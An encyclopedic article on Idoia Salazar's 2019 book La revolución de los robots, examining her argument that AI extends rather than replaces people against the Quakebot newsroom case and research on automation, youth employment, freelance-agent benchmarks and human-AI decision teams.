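# Idoia Salazar's book La revolución de los robots (2019)

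## The book, its author and its reception

*La revolución de los robots* ("The Robot Revolution"), whose subtitle translates as "How Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Affect Our Future", is a 2019 book for general readers by Idoia Salazar, a Spanish journalist and university lecturer. Salazar argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots can extend what people do without replacing them, provided that people learn to use the machines and that ethics guides their use. In 2019 she also co-founded OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory of the social and ethical impact of AI, of which she is now president.

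The fullest description of the book is a notice by Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Madrid. It begins with the fears the book addresses, which are the loss of privacy, of physical contact with other people, and of thousands of jobs. The foundation calls these fears understandable but thinks they often owe more to prejudice than to facts. To address them, Salazar set out to explain the coming changes, including their drawbacks, in simple terms for citizens with no technical training. She says in the notice that if someone tells people plainly what they stand to gain and lose, the transition may be a gentle walk rather than a new social divide.

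Nearly everything on record about the book's contents comes from this notice, and so from Salazar herself. Author profiles confirm the title. The Universidad Loyola library catalogue gives the year as 2019, listing the book among items similar to Selwyn's *¿Deberían los robots sustituir al profesorado?* (2019), on whether robots should replace teachers. Salazar's articles and later books show her thinking before and after 2019, but not necessarily what this book says.

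### Robots, AI and a fourth revolution

The subtitle joins two technologies that people often run together. Yoldi López (2024), reviewing a Spanish translation of Mark Coeckelbergh's book on robot ethics, describes robots as machines that can do many tasks autonomously or semi-autonomously. For AI, Salazar (2018), in *Los robots y la Inteligencia Artificial. Nuevos retos del periodismo*, an article on machines in newsrooms, goes to the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky: AI is the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if a human did them. (She also credits Minsky with coining the term in 1956. Historians usually give that credit to John McCarthy, who used it in a proposal the year before.)

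A robot has a body, but an AI system, such as a program that recommends films, doesn't need one. Robots without AI also exist, and are much older than such programs. General Motors introduced the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1961 to help build cars, and it worked by repeating stored movements. Salazar makes the same distinction when she discusses jobs, writing that even a robot without AI can replace a person in mechanical work. Engineers combine the two technologies when they give a physical machine some ability to plan and learn. CSIC, Spain's national research council, presents this as the next step for robotics, beyond machines such as the robot dog Aibo, which entertains its owner without words, or Aisoy1, which can hold a conversation in four languages.

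A third word, "algorithm", appears constantly in Salazar's writing and in the titles of two of her later books. In the 2018 article she defines it as a set of rules that, applied systematically to suitable input data, solves a problem in a finite number of elementary steps. This definition covers long division as well as AI. But she uses the word almost as a synonym for an AI program, as much Spanish journalism does, and it is best read that way in her work.

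The most important distinction is between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI does specific tasks. For example, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. General AI would be as broadly competent as a person. Some writers expect it to lead to a technological singularity, the supposed point at which self-improving machines surpass people in every respect.

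Spanish newspapers of the time tended to mix these subjects. On 2 April 2019 *El País* ran an interview with Nuria Oliver, then global director of data science at the telephone company Vodafone. In *La inteligencia artificial creará 58 millones de puestos de trabajo*, Mígel and Ruiz del Árbol (2019) promised 58 million new jobs in the headline and opened the text with distrust, easy jokes and "absolute fear". They then cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that a complete artificial intelligence could mean the end of the human species, a worry they said Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak shared. Hawking was talking about general AI, while the jobs in the headline depend on what narrow AI does to offices and factories, so his warning is not a reason to fear workplace software.

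The same mood appeared elsewhere. The previous October, Rubio (2018) had asked Ángel Bonet, who writes on business and technology, whether society might feel anguish about losing human control over machines. Bonet answered that it already did and would continue to. Salazar's own examples in the foundation's notice are much more practical: mechanical jobs, low-impact decisions, and medical and legal decisions. All of these can arise with narrow AI, without a machine that has a mind of its own.

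The book's title can be read with either kind of worry in mind. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which Salazar retells in the 2018 article: a company builds artificial humans to do heavy work, and they rise against their makers. In the same article she uses the phrase "una revolución de los robots" for the plot of the film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer turns the machines on people to protect humanity from itself. A year later she used nearly the same phrase as her book's title. It can still suggest an uprising, but the revolution she describes to the foundation is economic and technological.

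Around 2018 that revolution was usually called the fourth industrial revolution, following those of steam power, electricity and mass production, and computers. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularized the idea with a 2016 book. Carlos López Ariztegui of the business school ESIC, a contributor to Salazar's later book *El algoritmo y yo*, quotes Schwab's claim that the fourth revolution is unlike anything humanity has experienced before in scale, scope and complexity. The term was used loosely, more as a slogan than as a defined concept. López Ariztegui includes AI, robotics, blockchain, 5G networks, 3D printing, nanotechnology and quantum computing. In Spanish discussions of industry, the term also covered flexible factories, which adjust production to a stream of customer data and which a company can easily relocate.

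Salazar used the word "revolution" more narrowly. For her, the revolution came from the internet, AI and robotics, and would soon change people's daily routines if it had not already. She questioned whether society was ready for such a drastic change. She expected the new machines to spread faster in the United States than in Spain, because Americans have historically accepted new technology more readily. A plain-language book for Spanish citizens makes good sense as a response to that difference.

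Calling AI the fourth industrial revolution implies that the first three are a guide to what comes next, and Salazar relies on this. In the 2018 article she describes how steam engines and other machines took over arduous manual work and how most workers, after a long process, adapted to the new jobs that appeared. In the notice on the book she expects new tasks in handling the machines' data, "as happened in the preceding industrial revolutions". Yet the 2018 article also calls the present revolution unprecedented, much as Schwab does. These ideas are hard to reconcile, because if this revolution is unlike the earlier ones, the way those ended offers less reassurance about this one.

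### From search engines to AI ethics

Salazar holds a doctorate in journalism and worked for 17 years in the digital media of PRISA, the Spanish group that publishes *El País*. She ran research and development there and took part in projects that won competitive European Union funding. The projects dealt with the semantic web, a set of techniques for labelling online data by meaning so that software can distinguish, for example, the planet Mercury from the metal. Her department then had to apply these techniques in the group's own products.

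Salazar's first book was *Las profundidades de Internet* ("The Depths of the Internet"), published in 2006. According to its subtitle, it gives readers access to information that conventional search engines do not find, and a look at the "intelligent future of the Web". Search engines list only the pages their software has reached, so they often miss material in databases or behind search forms. The "intelligent future" is probably the semantic web, though the subtitle does not specify this. Like *La revolución de los robots*, published thirteen years later, the book sets out to explain a technology that most people use or fear without understanding it.

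By 2018 she was teaching on the international degrees of the Faculty of Communication and Humanities at CEU San Pablo University, a private university in Madrid, and leading a research group there called SIMPAIR (Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics). She had also begun to take part in the early international talks on rules for AI. In the article, she mentions Ethically Aligned Design, where professionals from several countries discussed how to write the best ethical code for AI, and the European AI Alliance, which the European Commission had set up. She had also spoken about the role of machines in journalism at a seminar on language and the press in San Millán de la Cogolla. When she wrote the book, she was a journalist with long experience of introducing software into newsrooms, and she had begun to specialise in ethics fairly recently. She was not an engineer or an economist,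 which is relevant to her arguments about what machines will be able to do and what will happen to employment.

OdiseIA followed on 17 September 2019, when its founders launched it at Google Campus as an independent non-profit association and, by its own description, the first observatory in Spain for the social and ethical impact of AI. It brought together companies, universities, institutions and private individuals to watch over the good use of AI and encourage its benefits for society, according to Fundación Pablo VI's *Nace ODISEIA, el primer observatorio del impacto social y ético*. When OdiseIA presented its plans for 2020 at CEU San Pablo University, its members included engineers, professors, lawyers and specialists in security and defence, according to the foundation's *OdiseIA 2020 el Estado no puede renunciar a regular la tecnología*.

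The observatory, OdiseIA, took over much of the book's programme. In *Una ética para los robots*, an article she signed as a founder and board member, Salazar gives OdiseIA two jobs, advice and education. She considers education fundamental because it can give society the knowledge to end prejudice and concentrate on the technology's real advantages and drawbacks. The foundation's notice describes the book's purpose in almost the same words. OdiseIA has companies and lawyers among its members, so it can reach beyond the book's buyers and also try to influence the people who build and regulate AI systems.

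### How people received it

The most substantial response to the book, a notice by Fundación Pablo VI, is also the least independent. The foundation wrote it to present the book, and it contains no criticism. The biography of Salazar at the end matches, in places word for word, the author's note that accompanies her 2018 article, so she probably supplied the text. It does not mention OdiseIA, which a founder would hardly leave out, and this suggests that the notice dates from before OdiseIA's launch in September. Salazar and the foundation had close ties in any case. Jesús Avezuela, the foundation's director general, joined OdiseIA's board and contributed to *El mito del algoritmo*, Salazar's next book, written with Benjamins, and to *El algoritmo y yo*. None of this makes the notice unreliable about what Salazar meant to say, but the notice is not evidence of how well she said it.

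No independent review of the book has been found. Many popular technology books sell without being reviewed, so its success or failure is unknown. Universidad Loyola's library catalogue lists it alongside works on medical robotics and the question of robot minds, but the entry doesn't show how many people read it.

The scholarly reception is clearer, but it concerns Salazar's 2018 article rather than the book. Later Spanish research on automation in newsrooms cites the article, for instance on how AI might help journalists handle data and check information. This is roughly what one would expect, since researchers tend to cite a journal article with a bibliography sooner than a book for the general public, even when the same person wrote both within a year or so.

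Otherwise the book is mentioned mainly in descriptions of its author. The *Scientist* profile by the European Parliament's European Science-Media Hub (ESMH) introduces Salazar as a specialist in the ethics of AI and names the book along with her 2006 book. The profile accompanies a piece on AI in data journalism, so the hub was at least as interested in her work on newsrooms as in the book. A later speaker profile, Global CIO Forum's *Dr. Idoia Salazar*, lists it as one of four books, after *El algoritmo y yo* (2021) and *El mito del algoritmo*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Idoia Salazar* also credits her with four books, but mentions her presidency of OdiseIA and her professorship first.

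These profiles show that Salazar, or whoever compiled them, continued to count the book among her credentials, but not what readers thought of it. When Ariel published Salazar's *Ya están aquí* (2026), on AI assistants that act for their users, its biographical note mentioned OdiseIA, her work with the Spanish government on AI regulation and her places on international expert groups, but none of her earlier books.

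## Salazar's case for machines that extend people

Salazar starts from the idea that humanity has reached a crossroads. In the notice by Fundación Pablo VI, she says that what people now do and decide about AI and robots may permanently determine the medium- and long-term future. She describes the book as a plea for a less apocalyptic and more conciliatory future, and adds that achieving it depends on us. She argues that machines will take over mechanical jobs and low-impact decisions, that new tasks will appear around their data, that people should keep a share in complex decisions, and that plain explanation may prevent a social divide.

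Everything else in Salazar's case depends on the premise of a crossroads, because advice would be pointless if the technology's effects were already fixed. Her article, which the journal *Doxa Comunicación* also printed in English as *Robots and Artificial Intelligence. New challenges of journalism* (2018), leaves less room for choice than the word "crossroads" suggests. In it she writes that AI will keep developing exponentially, that people must think quickly about how to manage the change, and that society must accept AI as one more technology. So people can choose how they use the machines and under what rules, but not whether to have them. It is also unclear who "we" are, since a reader of a popular book has little influence over the software a hospital buys.

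Salazar's forecast that mechanical work will be automated is the safest part of her argument. In the article, she gives the employer's reasons: a robot doesn't stop to eat, doesn't sleep, takes no holidays and doesn't protest about bad pay. The forecast only requires a machine that does repetitive work well enough and costs less than a person. "Low-impact" decisions are harder to define. A program that sorts job applications makes thousands of decisions that are small for the company, but any one of them may matter a great deal to the applicant.

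The promise of new tasks rests on historical analogy. For it to hold, there must be enough new work, and the people who lost the old work must be able to get it before their savings run out. In Salazar's account, the slow adaptation to steam power left most workers with easier lives than they had had in the fields. But she also writes that today's advances are arriving within a single generation, and she blames that speed for much of the crisis in journalism. The analogy is weakest here because, by her account, slowness helped make the earlier change bearable.

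Salazar recommends that people and machines share complex decisions, using the verb *debería* ("should"). Nothing in her forecast ensures that this will happen, since a hospital has the same reasons to save money as a factory, so someone has to insist on it. The reason she gives in Fundación Pablo VI's notice is that the person and the machine make each other more efficient. If that is the whole case, it holds only as long as the pair does better than the machine alone. A case based on accountability, or on a patient's wish to hear bad news from a person, would still hold if the machine alone did better.

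In 2018 Salazar had drawn the line between human and machine work differently. She wrote that experts all agreed AI would come last to sectors with an emotional component, because nobody yet foresaw machines supplying human closeness. A line based on what machines can't do has to move as they improve. The line in the foundation's notice is better because it depends on how much a decision matters and so can stay where it is, but it also needs more enforcement.

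The claim about plain explanation is also a forecast, and Salazar hedges it with "possibly". It holds only if the social divide comes largely from a lack of understanding. Some fears may come from this, but a cashier who understands a self-service checkout can still lose a job to it. Her confidence in explanation makes more sense given her account of where the fear came from.

### Science fiction and the fear of machines

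Near the start of the 2018 article, Salazar asks why a mathematical procedure with no apparent creativity or consciousness would frighten people. She looks for much of the answer in twentieth-century fiction. Books, films and television gave people images of robots long before they encountered one, and left them with prejudices for and against robots.

Salazar begins with the Čapek brothers. Josef imagined automatons in his 1917 story *Opilec*, three years before Karel wrote *R.U.R.* Karel named the play's robots after a Czech word that she translates as servant or worker. In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots follow three laws. A robot may not harm a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless obeying would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. Asimov later put a "zeroth" law above these, which forbids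 harm to humanity as a whole. Salazar thinks the scientists who build robots still have the original three laws in mind.

*Terminator* came next and, in Salazar's view, left audiences with reasonable doubts about whether intelligent machines would be good for people. Then, in *Her*, a man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a sweet female voice. Salazar argues that people learned from stories like these to attribute human characteristics to algorithms, even an awareness of good and evil.

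Her examples support that claim better than they support the one about fear. Samantha is not a killer, and neither are R2-D2 and C-3PO in *Star Wars*. In Spielberg's *A.I.* a robot boy wants to be a real child, and in *Bicentennial Man* a household robot gives up immortality so that a World Congress will recognise it as human. Many of the films make the machine sympathetic, and most give it an inner life, which the newsroom software she later discusses did not need. She also relies on plots and cites no survey of what audiences believed after watching, so the link between cinema and public fear remains a reasonable guess.

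Salazar also treats science fiction as a preview of real technology. This makes it harder to dismiss the genre as a source of prejudice, or to treat people who worry about robots after seeing the Terminator as simply misinformed. She mentions Princess Leia's hologram, a knife-resistant substance from the University of Delaware that reminds her of Captain America's shield, and a self-healing synthetic skin from Stanford. She writes that the technological singularity still looks unattainable, but that what seems like science fiction today may be real tomorrow. The publisher's synopsis of her 2026 book puts the singularity on the horizon.

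Salazar also finds a source of fear outside the cinema, in the speed of technological change. She cites Amber Case, a "cyborg anthropologist" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks technology is advancing too fast for people to absorb. Within a few years, for example, the computer went from filling a room to fitting in a pocket. Salazar calls the result technological shock, a mixture of fear of the unknown and a vague awareness of the advantages and drawbacks. Of all her explanations, this one gives the best reason to write a plain-language book, because a book can make vague ideas clearer.

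The article also tries to make robots less strange by giving them a history. Robots, Salazar writes, are a logical evolution of ideas that are centuries old. She goes from Heron of Alexandria's moving birds to a drinks-serving automaton by the engineer Al-Jazari, and on to Juanelo Turriano's wooden man, which crossed a street in sixteenth-century Toledo and begged for alms. Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck flapped its wings, ate, digested and defecated. (The digestion was a trick. Vaucanson had loaded the droppings beforehand.)

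The history shows a long fascination with such machines, but it doesn't support her case against modern fiction. It begins with Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, who guarded Crete by heating himself red-hot and hugging intruders to death. People were therefore imagining killer robots more than two thousand years before Hollywood. The history also includes a mechanical duck, but that replaced no workers, so it offers little comfort to people whose jobs are at risk. Salazar also kept using frightening images herself, as in the chapters "Lying Machines" and "War of the Machines" in her later book with Benjamins.

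### The earthquake report

The article's main example is Quakebot, a real but modest algorithm built by Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the *Los Angeles Times*. An earthquake shook Los Angeles on 17 March 2014, and Salazar says Quakebot produced the first written report three minutes later. Schwencke told Beaujon (2014) that he began experimenting with email alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) after the 2011 earthquake in Japan.

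When an alert arrives, the program checks whether the magnitude is above a threshold Schwencke set. If it is, Quakebot extracts the magnitude, location and depth, puts them into sentences he wrote in advance, and adds a map. It saves the result as a draft in the newspaper's publishing system and notifies the copy editors. The process involves no learning, so Quakebot is an AI only in the loose sense in which Salazar uses the term.

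The shaking woke Schwencke that morning, and he found the draft, quickly checked it for errors and published it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014), the post appeared at 6:30, three minutes before the *Los Angeles Daily News* had the story and nine before *LA Weekly*. Only television presenters already on air were faster. The often-quoted figure of three minutes between the quake and the post was Schwencke's own estimate, given to Slate (2014). It may have been closer to five, since the draft gave the time of the quake as 6:25.

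The draft put the magnitude at 4.7, which the USGS later lowered to 4.4. It also gave the epicentre's distance from Sacramento, 348 miles, a detail that few human reporters would have included. Slate reported that by noon writers and editors had updated the post 71 times and turned it into a front-page story, with a seismologist's comments on the city's "earthquake drought". The program could not assess damage, interview anyone or judge which facts mattered. The staff still did that work and decided whether to publish. Schwencke thought that Quakebot's main effect was to make everybody's job more interesting, not to eliminate jobs.

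Salazar is inconsistent about who decides to publish. At the start of the article she says the program always works under the supervision of the people in charge of the newspaper, but later she says it publishes "without human intervention". The reports from 2014 support the first version. This matters for her argument because Quakebot is a small example of a shared decision, rather than ordinary automation, only if an editor is involved. Even then it is a very easy case, since a reporter could write the same brief in ten minutes and nobody's health or freedom depends on it.

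The editor's part proved harder than it looks. In June 2017 Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara, and the newspaper published the report. The earthquake had happened in 1925. According to iMediaEthics, a site that covers errors in the press, researchers had been updating the old record when a software fault changed the year to 2025 and triggered an alert. False alarms were fairly common in the service, though rarely for such a big earthquake in such a populated area, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*.

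The newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication. If so, an editor let this one through though it was easy to check, since an earthquake of that size would have shaken Los Angeles before the email arrived. In 2014 Schwencke had his own evidence, because he had felt the tremor before he saw the draft. An editor who has only the machine's text and wants to publish within minutes can correct very little. The USGS responded by requiring a person to confirm automatic alerts. The *Los Angeles Times* kept the program and was still using it with an editor's review in 2025, according to the conference abstract *Navigating Earthquake Information in the Age of AI* (2025).

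### What is left for the journalist

Salazar titles her conclusion "A moment of change for the journalist, not for journalism". The principles of the profession stay the same, but journalists hand documentation, analysis and simple news to machines. Their job is then to organize the chaos of online data and back what they publish with their newspaper's reputation.

The abstract mentions that Salazar consulted experts, but the article contains no named interviews. She draws on the experts' published work and also credits conferences and online forums. On ethics she cites Nathalie Nevejans, who wants rules for the people who design and use robots, not for the robots themselves. On newsrooms she relies mostly on Francesco Marconi of the Associated Press news agency. He reported that automating company earnings reports and baseball tables had given the agency's staff 20% more time, which they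 spent on longer and deeper stories. His new workflow keeps the reporter, news editor, section head and proofreader, and adds an AI editor and a reporter who works with AI.

These posts look much like the new data tasks that Salazar promises in the notice on the book, and they are the best concrete support she offers for that promise. But the evidence comes from a news agency describing its own system, and a publisher short of money could use the same 20% to employ fewer people. Marconi also expected software to produce many versions of each story, adapted to a reader's personality, location and time of day. Editors could not check all of these versions as they can a single earthquake draft.

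In return, Salazar expects workers to retrain throughout their careers, and she writes that anyone who doesn't accept this will end up outside the system. This is much harsher than the gentle walk she describes in the foundation's notice. She also gives journalists the duty of explaining advances in AI, with their advantages and drawbacks, in plain language to people less ready for change. She set herself the same task in the book, which is the clearest overlap between the two works.

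Salazar was still describing the machine as a colleague in October 2019. In ESMH's *The use of AI in data journalism* (2019), she said it would be "like another worker" that helps the journalist make a decision, and that responsibility would usually fall on the manager. She preferred precautions to limits, and above all wanted journalists to know which database feeds an algorithm. She also thought that articles by AI could be more credible than those by journalists, because a machine can analyse more information than a person could in a lifetime. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a specialist in computational journalism at Northwestern University whom ESMH also interviewed, was more careful. He said some studies had found articles from templates slightly more credible, but more sophisticated text generation could introduce grammatical errors that undermined this. Salazar's other advice in the interview,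 "Beware of data!", is more relevant to the 1925 earthquake. Quakebot received that report from an official source, and neither the amount of data nor a credible style would have exposed the mistake.

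## Do machines replace people or work beside them?

When Salazar's book appeared, people who expected machines to replace workers could already cite *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and Oxford machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) described a debate split between fears of mass redundancy and reminders that societies had survived earlier upheavals. Salazar sided with those who made this historical argument.

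Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt most sure about, giving each a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then took nine O\*NET scores for abilities they thought machines would struggle with, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical model to predict the labels from these scores and used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and held 47% of US jobs. Another 19% of jobs were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% were in occupations below 0.3.

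When Frey and Osborne trained the program on half of the labels, it predicted the other half with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels were consistent, but not that they were right. If the researchers were too optimistic about driverless cars, the program would have learned their optimism and applied it to similar jobs.

Frey and Osborne were also more careful than most people who quoted them. They did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take. They called the jobs "potentially automatable" over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and their estimate left out wages, regulation and any new jobs technology might create. Thirteen years later the United States has not lost close to half its jobs, but the estimate is hard to refute because it had no deadline.

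Their predictions about which jobs were safe have held up poorly. They expected machines to lack creative and social intelligence for decades, so they thought low-paid work requiring few qualifications was most exposed. Since 2022, AI has spread fastest in writing, programming and image-making, and much of the worry is now about university graduates. Salazar assumed a similar barrier when she claimed in 2018 that AI would reach emotional work last.

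Ángel Bonet gave a Spanish version of the replacement view in his October 2018 interview. When Rubio asked whether the new machines would be competitors or collaborators, Bonet answered "both". He said robots would be able to do 47.5% of jobs in the coming years, and that today's children would compete with them for work. He gave no source, but the figure probably comes from the very similar Oxford estimate. He left out that estimate's timeframe of "perhaps a decade or two".

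Bonet also expected new professions, but not soon. He predicted a very difficult decade, with strikes against machines and unfilled vacancies because nobody had trained people for the new work. He wanted companies and institutions to share out income so that nobody was left out of the system. Salazar and Bonet therefore disagree mostly about timing, which matters a great deal to a worker of fifty, who may retire before the new professions arrive.

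### Lost tasks and new ones

Economists have a framework that fits both views. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a set of tasks that a company assigns to people or machines. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of a shirt company, whose tasks include design, knitting, accounting and sales. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. This effect always reduces labour's share of the value produced, and it may reduce the demand for workers even while making the company more productive.

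New tasks have the opposite effect. If people have a comparative advantage in them, companies need more labour, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Salazar predicts this effect when she forecasts new work around the machines' data. However, reinstatement needn't fully offset displacement. New tasks followed earlier industrial revolutions, but Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before Salazar's book to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

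Cheaper production can also save jobs by increasing sales. In a hypothetical example, a factory makes 1,000 shirts a day with 10 minutes of labour in each, or 10,000 minutes in total. If machines cut that labour by 40%, to 6 minutes per shirt, the factory must make and sell about 1,667 shirts a day, two thirds more than before, to keep all 10,000 minutes of work. If output rises by only a quarter, the factory needs 7,500 minutes, and a quarter of the work disappears.

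New tasks reduce the growth in output needed to keep employment level. If checking the machines and handling their data adds one minute of labour per shirt, output has to rise by only 43%. The factory may still be unable to sell that many shirts. Cutting labour from 10 minutes per shirt to 7 saves 30% of the wages. If wages make up half the price of a shirt, the factory can cut the price by at most 15%, and only if the machines cost nothing. That cut would have to raise sales by 43%. This could happen with a product people would buy far more of if it were cheaper, but most people already own enough shirts.

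### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

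Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

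One of their results bears on Salazar's distinction between replacing people and extending them. Using data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where AI mostly does tasks in a person's place from those where it mostly helps the person. Job losses among young workers were concentrated in the first group. In the second, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The result is encouraging for Salazar because it suggests that how AI is used matters, not just whether it is used. It is less encouraging if employers decide how to use AI by cost, as they probably will.

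The study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after US interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

Danish data show a similar pattern. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, then tracked their wage payments month by month. They measured each firm's employment against its existing trend and compared adopters with similar firms that reported no AI use. By late 2025, employment relative to trend was about 11% lower at the adopters than at the other firms, again through reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The gap was about 25% in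 the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% in others.

The whole Danish effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time posts. These shrinking firms employed too few people to affect the national total. Large adopters moved employment from exposed occupations to others but kept their total headcount on trend, which is closer to the adaptation Salazar hopes for. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the effect, since firms that adopt it early may also have different plans from other firms.

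In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government household survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is always highest in summer. The rate did not jump compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

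These results are compatible. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as a loss in an exposed occupation, but not as unemployed. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, so it could miss a modest effect. The studies so far don't support forecasts of mass unemployment, but they provide fairly good, though inconclusive, evidence that AI is closing some routes into skilled work.

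Those closed routes complicate Salazar's proposed remedy, education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes best for written knowledge, which is the core of formal education, and complements what people learn from experience. If so, a course in using AI may help an experienced employee more than a newcomer. Employers that hire fewer beginners also give fewer people the chance to gain experience. People who already have jobs can mistake a slowdown in hiring for a gentle transition.

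### Freelance projects from start to finish

Employment figures lag behind technology, so researchers also test AI's abilities directly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects already completed by professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The same work is given to an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps with software tools. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work, which three human evaluators compare with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which most evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

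In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Agents delivered corrupted files, child-like drawings and, in one case, eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%. By November Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

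More time and better tools explain some of the rise. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, scored only about 4% even after the organisers had extended the time limit and added software. Most of the later progress therefore probably came from better models.

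The 41.3% score covers only some kinds of freelance work, so it is not the share of all freelance jobs that AI can do, still less of all jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, teamwork and projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring. Every brief is complete from the start, so the agent never has to discover that the client wants something else. The selection also favours work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring AI to change jobs before it eliminates them, and people to spend more time planning, delegating and checking. This is close to Salazar's view, though a freelancer who sells only finished animations may have no clients for whom to delegate work to AI.

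There are some signs of new demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But both companies profit from such projects, and some freelancers could get larger budgets while others get less work.

Mazeika and colleagues also make an argument that weakens the historical analogy. When electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people could retrain for jobs that calculators couldn't do. But if an AI with general abilities can do nearly all current remote work, it can probably also learn new kinds of work as they appear, perhaps including the data tasks Salazar promises. People might still keep a comparative advantage in some tasks while computing power is scarce, but those tasks wouldn't necessarily pay a decent wage. Salazar's analogy has a reasonable chance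 of holding for narrow AI, but it gets weaker as systems become more general.

### Do people and machines decide better together?

Salazar recommends that people keep a share in complex decisions, such as those in medicine and law, because person and machine make each other more efficient. This can mean that the pair does better than the person alone, or better than either alone. Only the second claim gives a hospital with a good machine a performance-based reason to keep the doctor in the decision.

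Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, although it usually did better than people alone. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) explains that the losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed more promise. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

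Having a competent person check a machine's answers can make the results worse. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor reviews its answers and corrects 4 of the 10 mistakes, but also overrules 6 of the 90 correct answers. Together they get 88 right, two fewer than the machine alone, even though the doctor's corrections helped some patients. To improve on a good machine, a person has to know when to distrust it, which is a different skill from making the diagnosis.

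People might be able to learn that skill. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that the experiments gave participants little opportunity to learn how to work with the AI. Someone who never finds out which decisions were wrong can't learn when to overrule the machine. By this argument, the education Salazar emphasizes would need to give doctors feedback on their own decisions with a particular system, as well as a plain explanation of AI. Experiments have yet to show whether such training would reverse the average result.

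The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems. Adding one AI model to a group of people helped, and so did adding a person to a group of models.

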